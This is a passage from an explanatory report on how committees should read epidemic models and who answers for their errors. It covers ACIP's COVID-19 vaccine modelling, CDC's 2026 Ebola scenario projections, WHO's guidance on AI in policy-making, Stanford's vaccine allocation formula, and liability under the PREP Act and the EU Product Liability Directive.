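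## What committee members need to know before they vote

Advisory committee members can seldom check a model's recommendation the way a triage officer can check a score against the patient's record. They see a few slides about the model, ask questions for a few minutes, and vote on a rule that may cover millions of people.

### Four kinds of transparency

People who promise a "transparent" model may mean any of four things. They may publish its code so that others can run it. They may state its assumptions, such as how many people each patient infects. They may show its uncertainty, meaning how much the results would change if those assumptions were wrong. Or they may disclose its value choices, such as counting deaths prevented but ignoring infections.

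A doctor or a layperson can use the value choices straight away, because nobody needs mathematics to ask why a model counts deaths but not years of life. Stated assumptions are nearly as useful. A nurse who knows that most patients arrive a week after falling ill can object to a model that assumes they isolate after two days. Information about uncertainty helps if the modellers explain whether it would change the choice. For example, a member who reads that vaccinating older adults first saves the most lives unless the vaccine works half as well in them knows what to ask the vaccine's makers. A margin of error on an infection rate is of very little use without that explanation.

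Code is the least useful of the four during a meeting. For example, the British government relied partly on CovidSim, an Imperial College London model, before announcing a lockdown in March 2020, but the code did not become public until late April, after software engineers had helped to tidy it. CovidSim simulates infection passing between people in homes, schools and workplaces. It follows rules that its programmers wrote and uses no machine learning. Neil Ferguson's team published its projections on 16 March, a week before the lockdown announcement. They included about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody acted.

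Many programmers then criticised the code as old and badly organised. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the public version and reproduced the main results of the March report. This showed that the software did what the team had described, but a program can run correctly and still give wrong results if its assumptions are wrong. *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling et al., 2021) examined those assumptions and found that 19 of the model's 940 parameters affected the results most. Uncertainty in the outputs could be up to three times the uncertainty in these inputs.

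A minister in March 2020 could have used a list of those 19 inputs, with a note on how well anyone knew each one, but not thousands of lines of code. Publishing the code still matters because nobody outside Imperial could have drawn up the list without it. Committee members benefit indirectly, by asking who outside the team has run the model and what they found.

### Older adults or essential workers

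The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get vaccines. In autumn 2020 it had to decide who would get COVID-19 vaccines after health workers. The candidates were about 87 million other essential workers, more than 100 million adults with high-risk medical conditions, and 53 million people aged 65 or over.

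CDC's modellers used a compartmental model, which sorts people into compartments such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and uses equations to move them between compartments. At the committee's meeting on 30 October, Biggerstaff presented the effect of vaccinating each candidate group first (*Modeling Strategies for the Initial Allocation of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccines*, 2020). Dooling updated the results on 23 November, raising the vaccine's assumed efficacy from 70% to 90% (*Phased Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines*, 2020).

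| Assumption about the vaccine | Extra deaths averted by starting with people 65 and over | Extra infections averted by starting with another group |
|---|---|---|
| October: blocks infection | 1–4% | 1–5% |
| October: prevents severe disease only | 2–11% | – |
| November: blocks infection | 0.5–2% | 1–3% |
| November: prevents severe disease only | 2–6.5% | – |

Vaccinating older people first prevented more deaths, while starting with either of the other groups prevented more infections. The vaccine work group, which prepared the committee's options, called the differences between the strategies "minimal" and concluded that the committee could choose the order largely on ethical and practical grounds. It also found that when the vaccine arrived mattered more than the order of the groups, because doses did the most good before cases rose.

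#### What the percentages left out

The differences were small partly because the modelled strategies were so similar. Every strategy gave the first 20 million courses to health workers, the next 20 million to one of the three groups, and the remaining 160 million to everyone in the three groups who was still waiting. The strategies therefore differed only in who received 20 million of the 200 million courses, about four weeks' supply at the assumed pace. Committee members could not infer from "minimal" that a dose does about as much good in a 30-year-old worker as in an 80-year-old. By mid-November, COVID-19 had killed about 649 of every 100,000 Americans aged 80 or over and about three of every 100,000 aged 25 to 34.

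The percentages were also ambiguous. "6.5% more deaths averted" could mean 6.5% more than another strategy averted, or an extra 6.5% of all the deaths expected without a vaccine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200,000 people would die without a vaccine and that starting with essential workers would save 80,000 of them. Starting with older people would then save another 5,200 on the first reading and another 13,000 on the second. In this example, even the smallest difference in the November slides, 0.5%, would be at least 400 people. Whether 400 deaths are "minimal" is a value judgement that committee members could have made themselves if the slides had given numbers of people.

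Biggerstaff stated the assumptions plainly. The modelled epidemics were illustrations, not forecasts, everyone offered a vaccine accepted it, and essential workers could reduce their contacts at work only 35% as much as other adults. He also presented uncertainty in a form that a clinician can use, by showing an assumption that would change the answer. If an infection-blocking vaccine worked half as well in older people, all three strategies would prevent a similar share of deaths.

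#### How the scores added up

The work group marked each candidate group from one plus to three on science, implementation and ethics. It split ethics into three principles.

| | Essential workers | High-risk conditions | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | +++ | +++ | +++ |
| Implementation | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Ethics: more benefit, less harm | +++ | ++ | +++ |
| Ethics: justice | +++ | ++ | ++ |
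| Ethics: reducing health inequities | +++ | + | + |
| Ethics overall | +++ | + | + |

Based on these scores, the work group proposed vaccinating essential workers next, followed by older adults and people with high-risk conditions. It gave its reasons publicly. Many essential workers could not work from home, and about a quarter lived in low-income families. Racial and ethnic minorities held a disproportionate share of many essential jobs but were under-represented among people over 65. Protecting workers would also keep services running for everyone else.

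The work group published its marks, so an outsider can check them, and the overall ethics mark for older adults looks odd. Older adults got three pluses on one ethical principle, two on another and one on the third, an average of two, but only one plus for ethics overall. The slides give no rule for combining the marks. If a committee member had added up the pluses for science, implementation and overall ethics, essential workers would have led older adults by eight to seven. With two pluses for ethics, older adults would have tied. The work group may never have added up the marks, but a member could fairly have asked how it combined the three ethics marks into one.

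Group scores also hide differences within each group. Essential workers included people in information technology as well as farm workers and police officers, so a healthy 25-year-old programmer could have been vaccinated before an 80-year-old man from a minority that the equity score was meant to help. A defender of the proposal could reply that states cannot assess 87 million people one by one, and that using a simple category gets people vaccinated sooner. Americans seemed to lean slightly toward putting older people first. In a Harris Poll that Dooling showed the committee, 71% wanted priority for older people and 60% for essential workers.

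The committee's final recommendation, made on 20 December, split the groups (Dooling, Marin and colleagues, 2020). It put people aged 75 and over and frontline essential workers next in line, followed by people aged 65 to 74, younger adults with high-risk conditions and the remaining essential workers. The October and November slides had not compared this mix with the other options. In modelling published in 2022, this mix and starting at age 65 were among the strategies that prevented the most deaths.

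The modelling narrowed the choice but did not settle it. It showed that no order would be disastrous, and the committee then decided on grounds it had put in writing. The members did not have the number of lives at stake or the rule for combining the scores, though both would have fitted on a single slide.

### The Ebola projection of June 2026

ACIP's members at least knew roughly how many people had died, but nobody knew this about the Bundibugyo outbreak when CDC projected its course in June 2026. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval et al., 2026) therefore gives projections for several possible death tolls.

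Their model is a branching process, a simulation that follows rules set by its designers and uses no machine learning. Each run starts with one person who catches the virus from an animal. That person infects a random number of others, who can infect more people in turn. The basic reproduction number, or R0, is the average number of people each patient infects when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. The team kept only the runs that resembled the real outbreak, with the first death by 24 April and total deaths reaching an assumed 50, 100 or 200 by 24 May. It collected 500 such runs for each assumed toll. By 24 May, Congo had reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected deaths.

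From 24 May onwards, the simulation isolated a fixed share of patients, on average two days after they fell ill. Isolated patients infected nobody else. With 50 deaths at the start, the share of runs that passed 20,000 cases by 22 August was 65% with 20% of patients isolated, 17% with 50% isolated, and 1% with 70% isolated. Outbreaks were larger when the simulation started with more deaths. With 200 deaths at the start, 42% of runs passed 10,000 cases even when 70% of patients were isolated.

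#### From scenario to headline

Jason Asher, who directs CDC's forecasting centre, said that "a scenario is not a forecast" at the press briefing recorded in CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). When reporters asked what share of patients was actually being isolated, Satish Pillai, who led the agency's Ebola response, could not give a percentage but believed it was towards the low end of the scenarios.

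That answer brought the scenario much closer to a forecast. If 20% isolation leads to 20,000 cases in 65% of runs, and the official in charge thinks isolation is near 20%, a listener will conclude that 20,000 cases are likely. The headline of 1News' *Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20000 cases* (2026) left out the condition, though the article explained it. The article also noted that some of the CDC's modelled numbers from the West African epidemic in 2014 were far off.

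To turn the scenarios into a forecast, somebody has to say how likely each one is. Suppose that a board member in June thought there was a 60% chance that responders would isolate about 20% of patients, a 30% chance that they would isolate half, and a 10% chance that they would isolate 70%. Starting from 50 deaths, the chance of at least 20,000 cases would be

0.6 × 65% + 0.3 × 17% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 44%.

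A more hopeful colleague who put those chances at 20%, 50% and 30% would get about 22%. CDC didn't publish weights like these. People who know Ituri's roads, militias and treatment centres are better placed to estimate them than modellers in Atlanta.

#### The assumption that mattered most

The EU's disease agency, ECDC, reviewed the projection twelve days later in its *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026). It noted that CDC's median R0 was 2.51, while an estimate from an earlier Bundibugyo outbreak in Congo was 1.37, and warned that the projection might be too high. Another modelling group's range for the current outbreak, 1.29 to 3.06, included both figures.

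A short calculation shows what this meant for a board. An outbreak shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If isolated patients infect nobody, and leaving aside the people they infect before isolation, responders need to isolate a share of patients greater than

1 − 1/R0.

With an R0 of 2.51, 60% of patients must be isolated to stop the outbreak growing, and with an R0 of 1.37, 27% must be. A health minister who could hope to isolate 40% would expect the outbreak to shrink with the lower R0 and keep growing with the higher one. The briefing should have given R0 as much room as the 65%.

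ECDC added that analysts' expectations, preferred methods and ways of framing a question can influence their results. CDC was fairly open about its framing. Pillai told reporters that the reports were partly meant to show the need for money and staff. That is a legitimate purpose, but it gives a team a reason to put its worst scenario first, so committee members should also look at the other scenarios.

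#### What the later counts could show

*Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease* (Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congo had 5,458 confirmed cases and 2,606 confirmed deaths on 21 August, the day before the projection's end date. WHO counted 5,794 cases on 26 August. These figures do not establish that CDC's warning was wrong by a factor of nearly four.

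The simulation counted every case, while the official total includes only laboratory-confirmed cases. In mid-June, one of the groups ECDC reviewed estimated that true infections were between 3.0 and 10.2 times the reported number. If there were still at least 3.7 cases for each confirmed one in August, the outbreak had passed 20,000 cases. The ratio may have fallen as laboratories opened, but in August staff were still testing only 72% of the suspected cases they judged credible, and 59% of confirmed deaths occurred outside treatment units.

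No one knows which scenario came true, either. Kabasele and colleagues list the share of patients isolated within 24 hours as "not available". They do give a figure of 15–20% for July, but in the text it is the share of new cases who were already known contacts, while in a note to the table it refers to isolation.

The August count therefore fits at least three accounts of the summer. Responders may have isolated many more patients than Pillai feared. They may have isolated few, but the virus spread less easily than CDC had assumed, or frightened families avoided the sick, a change the model left out. Or the outbreak may have been several times larger than the official count. A board would continue its current response if it believed the first account but send more laboratories if it believed the third, so it needs more than the total to decide.

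Judging the modellers' percentages would require counting hits and misses over many projections, because even outcomes given a perfectly calibrated 65% chance fail to happen about a third of the time.

WHO's projection was easier to check because it was for confirmed cases. The central scenario in a WHO study projected about 8,210 by September. The count was 7,890 on 23 September, according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026). At the pace of those weeks, the total would have been about 6,200 on 1 September and 8,210 around the 27th. A board member who had heard only "8,210 by September" could call the scenario a third too high or almost exactly right, depending on whether that meant the start or the end of the month. An exact date is easy to include and would prevent this confusion.

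By 2 December, more than three months after CDC's end date, WHO had counted 12,550 confirmed cases, well below 20,000. Growth had slowed a great deal. Cases doubled about every ten days between early May and 1 June, according to Gavi's *Could mobile phone data help predict where Ebola will spread next?* (2026). At that rate, Congo's 363 confirmed cases on 2 June would have become about 93,000 by 21 August. Instead, the confirmed total doubled about every 20 days over that period and about every 86 days from then until December. A committee member who extended the early curve would have been much further off than CDC's model, which at least allowed for isolation.

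In June, a committee member could reasonably infer that isolating more patients quickly would make a very large outbreak less likely, since this held for every starting toll and would also hold for a lower R0. They could also infer that a disaster was plausible enough to prepare for. The projection did not justify claiming that 20,000 people would probably fall ill, or claiming in August that the danger had been exaggerated.

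#### Percentages of what?

Another of the reviewed models produced figures that were even easier to misread. Epistorm, a group led by Northeastern University, gave Rwanda 23.5% of the risk of importing Ebola, Tanzania 15.5% and Kenya 14.8%. These shares of the total risk show where the virus would be most likely to arrive if at least one case reached another country by air. They do not mean that Rwanda had nearly one chance in four of a case. To judge that chance, a minister needs an estimate like the one ECDC made for Europe, of one infected traveller in every 26,000 from the affected area.

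The ranking was still useful for deciding which airports to prepare first. The Rio Times reports that Kenya later had a cluster of nine cases and that Nigeria had one, in a woman who had flown from Uganda via Addis Ababa.

For a board inside Congo, the most useful model may have been one that did not project the total number of cases. In a study that Gavi describes, researchers found that mobile-phone data on people's movements in March, before anyone had noticed the outbreak, strongly predicted which health zones later reported cases, while the size of a zone's population did not. A committee deciding where to place ten mobile laboratories needs to know where the virus will go next, and a better estimate of the number of cases in August would help little with that decision. The researchers did this work after the fact, so it shows only what officials could have known in May.

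### WHO's paper on AI in policy-making

The models in both emergencies were mostly equations and simulations that specialists could explain. Explanations will be harder to get as officials turn to machine learning and language models. WHO's *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026), a discussion paper for policy-makers, regulators, health managers and developers, sets out how governments might use such systems without handing over their judgement.

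The paper covers three stages of policymaking, and WHO sees benefits and dangers at each: understanding the problem, designing a response, and carrying it out. Software can combine hospital, laboratory and travel data to spot an outbreak, but it may miss people who rarely appear in records. It can compare the likely effects of closing schools or restricting travel, but it tends to give more weight to aims that are easy to measure than to aims such as social cohesion. After a policy starts, software can track the results, but officials may become reluctant to change course when the dashboard shows good results.

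WHO's central recommendation is to treat an AI system's findings as provisional. People should frame the question, judge the quality of the evidence, interpret the results in context, weigh the ethics and handle any task that requires a value judgement. WHO also asks for documented assumptions, traceable inputs and reasons that others can review. These closely match stated assumptions and named value choices, the two kinds of transparency that lay committee members can use most easily.

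WHO's recommendation of "human-in-the-loop decision gateways" is sound but general. It doesn't specify what the reviewer must see, how long the review should take, or what happens if the reviewer refuses. Experiments on human review suggest that these details determine whether a reviewer catches anything. WHO also counts faster policy-making among AI's main benefits and the loss of officials' capacity for independent judgement among its risks, but the paper doesn't resolve the tension between the two. If evidence arrives in an hour instead of a month, the committee may have only an hour to question it.

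WHO presents the paper as a basis for discussion, so no government has to follow it. The paper's definition of AI includes statistical methods, which helps in an emergency because a ministry could not avoid the advice by arguing that its model is only statistics.

### An assistant that answers officials' questions

WHO's African office has built a system of the kind the paper discusses. Its Preparedness Data Exchange, an early-warning platform announced in March 2026, combines risk scores for many kinds of hazard with data on laboratories, health workers, climate, emergency operations and news coverage to give a single picture of each country's risk. According to *From Data to Decisions*, WHO's launch announcement on allAfrica, the platform's chatbot gives "source-cited, auditable answers" drawn from datasets that WHO has validated.

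A chatbot that cites its sources is better than one that doesn't, because an official can open the source and find the number, but a correct citation does not guarantee a correct answer. For example, an official might ask how many Ebola cases to expect by late August, and the chatbot might reply that there is a 65% chance of more than 20,000, with a link to CDC's report. The number is in the report, but the answer omits the condition about isolation, so an official who acts on it would be mistaking a scenario for a forecast.

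When data are missing, a language model may also give the nearest number it can find instead of correctly answering that no figure exists. For example, nobody had a current figure for the share of patients isolated in August, but a model asked for it might give the 15–20% from July. Before relying on an assistant, a ministry could ask it 20 questions that the data cannot answer and count how often it answers that the data are missing.

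The combined risk assessment also depends on choices that readers can't learn from a citation, such as how much weight to give a climate alert relative to a shortage of laboratory staff. If changing those weights would move a country from tenth to third on a list for emergency supplies, the officials who use the list should know who set the weights and why.

WHO says epidemiologists and surveillance officers remain central to interpreting the results, and the system should strengthen national teams rather than replace them. The announcement gives no figures on how often the assistant is right. A committee member who receives one of its answers should therefore ask for the source itself and the name of someone who has read it.

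### A disclosure page for boards

A board can ask for all of this on one page, several days before it votes. The model's developers should fill in the page, and someone outside the team should check it. The developers should be free to write "not known", because learning that an important answer is missing may help the board more than anything else on the page. The right-hand column shows what a board might have received for CDC's June projection.

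| What the board should ask | CDC's Ebola projection |
|---|---|
| What decision is this for? | How many staff and beds to send, and how soon |
| What kind of system is it, and who built it? | A simulation with hand-set rules, by CDC's forecasting centre |
| Is the result a forecast or a scenario? | A scenario. CDC has not said how likely each level of isolation is |
| What is the main result, with its conditions? | 65% of runs pass 20,000 cases by 22 August if 50 people had died by 24 May and responders isolate 20% of patients |
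| What exactly does it count? | All cases, including those that no laboratory confirms |
| Which assumption matters most, and how good is the evidence? | Each patient infects about 2.5 others. An earlier outbreak of the same virus suggests 1.4 |
| What would change the answer? | Isolating 70% of patients cuts the 65% to 1% |
| What is not known? | The true number of deaths, and the share of patients now isolated |
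| What does the model leave out? | People avoiding the sick, and the effect of moving staff from other diseases |
| Who gains and who loses under each option? | Not modelled. More staff for Ituri may mean fewer for measles or malaria elsewhere |
| Which value choices remain for the board? | How much harm to other patients to accept in order to reduce the chance of a very large outbreak |
| Who outside the team has checked it? | The EU's disease agency, which thinks it may be too high |
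| When will someone compare it with events? | Every week until 22 August, by a named official who reports to the board |

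## Who answers for errors

A board can get honest answers to all its questions and still approve a rule that harms people. Someone should then be accountable, and accountability covers four separate duties: explaining the decision, taking the blame, paying compensation and correcting the fault.

### Four duties that can come apart

Suppose a hospital's software attaches one patient's blood results to another's record, and a man who should have had a ventilator dies without one. The hospital could meet any one of the four duties to his family and neglect the other three.

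| Duty | What the family gets | How a hospital can meet it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | A true account of how the decision came about | It publishes a full report that finds nobody at fault |
| Taking blame | An admission that the decision was wrong | The chief executive resigns, but the software stays in use |
| Paying compensation | Money for the loss | The insurer pays on condition that nobody discusses the case |
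| Correcting the fault | Protection for the next patient | An update fixes the software, and the family never hears of it |

The duties may fall to different people or organizations. Perhaps only the software company can repair the program, only the triage officer knows why they didn't question the score, and only the hospital has the money to pay. An apology from the chief executive doesn't fulfill anyone else's duty.

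### Stanford's first 5,000 doses

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a hospital system and medical school in California, was about to receive its first COVID-19 vaccines. Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* (2020) lists 3,900 doses for the main hospital and 975 for a sister hospital, for a workforce of more than 35,000. Experts in ethics, infection control and operations had drawn up principles for the order in which staff would be vaccinated. The planning committee included a member of ACIP, the federal vaccine committee.

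Stanford ranked its staff for COVID-19 vaccination with a hand-written formula that used no machine learning. Each employee got a score between 0 and 3.48, with higher scores earning earlier doses, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). The score depended on age, job and state guidelines. The age points favoured the oldest and youngest staff, roughly those over 65 and under 25. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) lists the job factors: how common COVID-19 was in the person's role and department, the percentage of tests there that came back positive, and the share of the hospital's tests that came from that role.

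Stanford's formula gave residents, the doctors in training who staff much of the hospital, low scores for both age and location. They have finished medical school, so most are too old for the points for young staff and decades too young for those for older staff. They also move between units, so they had no assigned location and got no priority for one, as Alisha Tolani, a chief resident, explained in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020). NHS Digital assumed the highest risk when a patient's sex or ethnicity was missing, but Stanford's formula apparently counted a missing location as no risk.

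The formula put seven of more than 1,300 residents among the first 5,000 people. Some senior doctors who had worked from home since March made the list.

#### When the leaders knew

The chief residents wrote to Stanford's leaders on Thursday 17 December. They believed that someone had identified the error on Tuesday and that the leaders had decided not to revise the plan before releasing it, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020).

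Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, gave a different account to the student newspaper. He said the lists had been drafts for review, which "became published and interpreted as final", and that corrections began on Thursday morning. He declined to say whether the leaders had known of an error before the lists went out. In their apology, the leaders admitted that they "should have acted more swiftly to address the errors". That fits the residents' account better than his, though they gave no date.

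#### The protest and the revision

On Friday morning, more than a hundred residents and fellows protested at the hospital. "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work," a manager, Tim Morrison, told the protesters. Later that day, the hospital's leaders apologised by email and took "complete responsibility".

Stanford first replaced the formula with a queue. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that Andrea Henkel, a resident, waited 90 minutes for her injection and described "a free-for-all" that lasted until the day's doses ran out. Some departments corrected the allocation themselves. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports that the head of surgery asked colleagues on the list to bring a resident to receive the dose in their place.

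Stanford then asked department heads to name the people at highest risk. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had gone to the clinic for a dose. The revised method sorted workplaces into three levels of exposure and still included age and illness as factors. Stanford set up a governance committee and a public dashboard, and promised chief residents a place on hospital committees.

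Of the four duties, Stanford best met the duty to correct the error, acting within days. It took the blame as an institution but named nobody who had approved the list. Its explanation was poor. The hospital declined to discuss the formula with reporters, and the public learned about the inputs from a slide that *MIT Technology Review* obtained. News reports mention no compensation. To win any, a resident who caught COVID-19 that week would have had to prove that a slightly earlier dose would have prevented the infection.

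### Did the algorithm fail?

Nobody has reported an arithmetic mistake in Stanford's scores. The formula followed the rules its designers wrote, so "the algorithm failed" is true only in the sense that those rules were bad. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, compared Stanford's explanation to blaming a hammer for missing the nail. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, describes a rules-based formula in its entry but lists the technique as machine learning. Someone who relied on that label would look for bias in training data that never existed.

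Sehgal offered a better defence. Any formula has to weigh the danger of severe illness against exposure at work, and hospitals can reasonably differ on the balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 68-year-old doctor working at home has a 1% chance of catching COVID-19 before the next vaccine delivery and a 2% chance of dying if infected. The doctor's risk of death is 2 in 10,000. A 29-year-old resident in intensive care has a 10% chance of infection but only a 0.02% chance of dying if infected, so the resident's risk of death is 2 in 100,000. A hospital would vaccinate the older doctor first if it wanted to prevent deaths among its staff, but the resident first if it wanted to prevent infections or keep its wards running.

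But Stanford had already told the public that it would focus first on staff caring for patients in "higher acuity settings", where patients were sickest. The formula served a different aim, and the leaders apparently did not notice. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, gave the most useful explanation. The formula placed most residents within the first 10,000 doses, but the leaders did not recognise that almost none would be in the first 5,000. That made the list indefensible with 5,000 doses, even though it looked acceptable with 10,000.

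| Possible check | Would it have caught the error? |
|---|---|
| Recalculating some scores | No, because the sums were apparently right |
| Reading one person's result at a time | Probably not, because a single low score looks plausible |
| Listing everyone with no location | Yes, because residents would have filled the list |
| Counting each job group among the first 5,000 | Yes, within minutes |
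| Asking a resident to look at the inputs | Probably, because residents know that they change units |

The count takes the least effort of these. If Stanford had drawn 5,000 names at random from 35,000, about 186 residents would have been among them, but a rule meant to favour exposed staff selected only seven. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have emailed staff a form asking for their job, age and level of training, and seen the problem very quickly.

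These checks also needed someone who could stop the release. If the residents are right about Tuesday, a check found the error, but nobody with the authority to delay the list did so. One neurology resident held "the ones who ultimately approved the decisions" responsible and said no department head or chief resident had taken part.

A simpler rule could have prevented much of this. UC San Francisco's hospital put everyone who worked in its COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, into one priority group and used a lottery to offer early appointments. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated there were nurses and residents.

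### The moral crumple zone

Stanford's managers blamed a formula for a decision made by people. After many accidents with automated systems, the blame goes instead to the person working most closely with the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation.

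One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes but objects to ending the inquiry there.

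A triage officer is in a similar position.

| | The score was right | The score was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The officer followed it | The family can object only to the protocol | The officer's name is on the order, though the error was elsewhere |
| The officer overrode it | The officer caused the error | The right patient gets the ventilator, but another family can complain that the officer broke the protocol |

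The sedated woman's score of 9 should have been a 5. If she dies, her family will probably ask first about the officer, who never saw her drug chart. A fairer inquiry would ask whether a careful officer with the same screen and few minutes could have noticed the mistake. If not, the people who designed the form without a line for sedation are responsible, and perhaps also a treating doctor who knew and said nothing. But an officer who had the drug chart open and signed without reading it deserves the blame.

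*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) explains why, under English law, the clinician is the easiest person to sue when an AI error harms a patient. A patient who sues the software company must find and prove a defect in a program that few people understand. Suing the clinician takes less evidence, and the hospital, as the employer, has to pay for the clinician's negligence. The clinician therefore seldom pays personally, but the claim still depends on a finding that the clinician was at fault. Clinicians could ask the company to contribute, unless the company's contract excludes that.

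A doctor may also face a claim for ignoring the software. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that once an accurate tool becomes standard, failing to use it could be negligent. In countries with no specific rules, clinicians have to guess. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said the lack of an answer in Jordanian law made each AI-assisted decision feel "like standing on sand".

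Lawton and colleagues suggest that the software predict the result of each treatment instead of recommending one, so that the clinician makes a real decision and can fairly answer for it. This would work less well for triage, where a binding protocol exists partly to limit the officer's discretion.

#### Where jurors put the blame

Some people blame the AI, although it cannot pay compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in written cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, including one about a weight-loss plan and one about a faked kidnapping. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it, and the AI. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person, and divided the fault again among the other three.

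In the first round, 36% gave some fault to the AI. In the second, some of that fault "leaked" to the user or the victim instead of moving to the company in 27% to 73% of these records, depending on how the researchers calculated it. For example, a juror might first give the AI 30%, the company 40%, the user 20% and the victim 10%, and then give the company 50%, the user 35% and the victim 15%. Of the AI's 30 points, 20 would have leaked. On a loss of $100,000, the victim would bear $15,000 instead of $10,000. In a state that bars claims by anyone partly at fault, the victim would get nothing under either division.

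The participants judged the cases alone and online, without the arguments and deliberation of a real trial, and none of the cases involved triage. A patient waiting for a ventilator has done little that a juror could fault. Any blame that shifts would therefore be more likely to fall on the user, who in a hospital is the clinician.

### Who can be sued

A family that sues over a wrong ranking usually has to prove that the ranking caused the death, often on the standard of "more likely than not". Patients A, B and C in the earlier example had survival chances of 80%, 60% and 35% with the ventilator, and 50%, 10% and 5% without it. Of every 100 patients like A who go without, 50 die, and 30 of those would have lived with it. The chance that the ranking caused A's death is therefore 30 in 50, or 60%. For B it is 50 in 90, or 56%. For C it is 30 in 95, or 32%, which falls short of the standard.

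A's family could win under that standard and C's would lose, although both patients' chances of survival fell by the same 30 percentage points. Many protocols also rank patients with poor chances last. Some courts compensate for a lost chance, which would treat the two families more alike.

#### The PREP Act

In the United States, many such claims would never reach that stage. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the health secretary declare immunity for the use of "covered countermeasures", which include vaccines, drugs and protective equipment. The immunity protects the people who make, distribute and give them, along with "program planners", such as officials who set the rules for a vaccination campaign. It does not depend on other emergency declarations. ASPR's *Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act*, the government's official page,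 notes that the immunity did not automatically end with the COVID-19 emergency.

The law refers to losses from the "administration" or "use" of a countermeasure. Courts disagreed with the government about whether that includes a decision to withhold one. In the earlier case *Casabianca v. Mount Sinai Medical Center*, a court refused immunity to a provider that had withheld a vaccine from a man because he was outside the priority groups. Several courts had recently followed that ruling when the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) declared in October 2020 that it "was wrong", according to Sidley's *HHS Issues New Advisory Opinion Regarding the Scope of Immunity* (2020).

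HHS set out its reasoning in *Advisory Opinion 21-01 on the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2021), dated 8 January. Suppose a clinic has one dose, two people ask for it, and the nurse gives it to the more vulnerable person. The other goes without only because the first was vaccinated, so the refusal "relates to" the use of the vaccine, and immunity can apply. But a facility that never made any decision, for instance about buying masks, may not be protected. Four days later, *Advisory Opinion 21-02 on the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2021) added that a provider did not have to follow ACIP's order of priority to be immune.

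On this reading, Stanford would probably have been immune if a resident had sued, because the hospital had consciously chosen an order of priority, even if it chose badly. The main exception to immunity is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and those claims go through a special federal procedure in Washington. HHS said its January opinion did not have the force of law, so a court could still follow *Casabianca*.

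The Act also leaves gaps, because a nurse's time is not a countermeasure and much of the rationing during COVID-19 came from a lack of staff. Some states passed their own immunity laws to cover care during the emergency more broadly. New York's law, from April 2020, protected hospitals and clinicians who treated patients in good faith. It made an exception for gross negligence, but decisions resulting from a shortage of staff or resources did not count as gross negligence. The state repealed the law a year later.

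#### The European Union's new directive

Europe is moving towards more liability for software. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), treats software and AI systems as products, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

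The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Fewer than four months before that date, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the old rules, though a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains.

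Two changes should help patients. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court will also be able to presume either, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. These changes address the problem Lawton and colleagues describe, but the United Kingdom has left the EU and keeps its 1987 law.

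The directive would still leave out many ranking systems from the COVID-19 pandemic. It does not treat information as a product, so it excludes a printed protocol even if it covers software that calculates the same score. It also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Above all, a program that correctly applies a hospital's criterion is not defective merely because the patient it ranks last dies. The family would have to challenge the hospital's choice of criterion under national law, where the directive still allows claims based on fault.

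### For and against immunity

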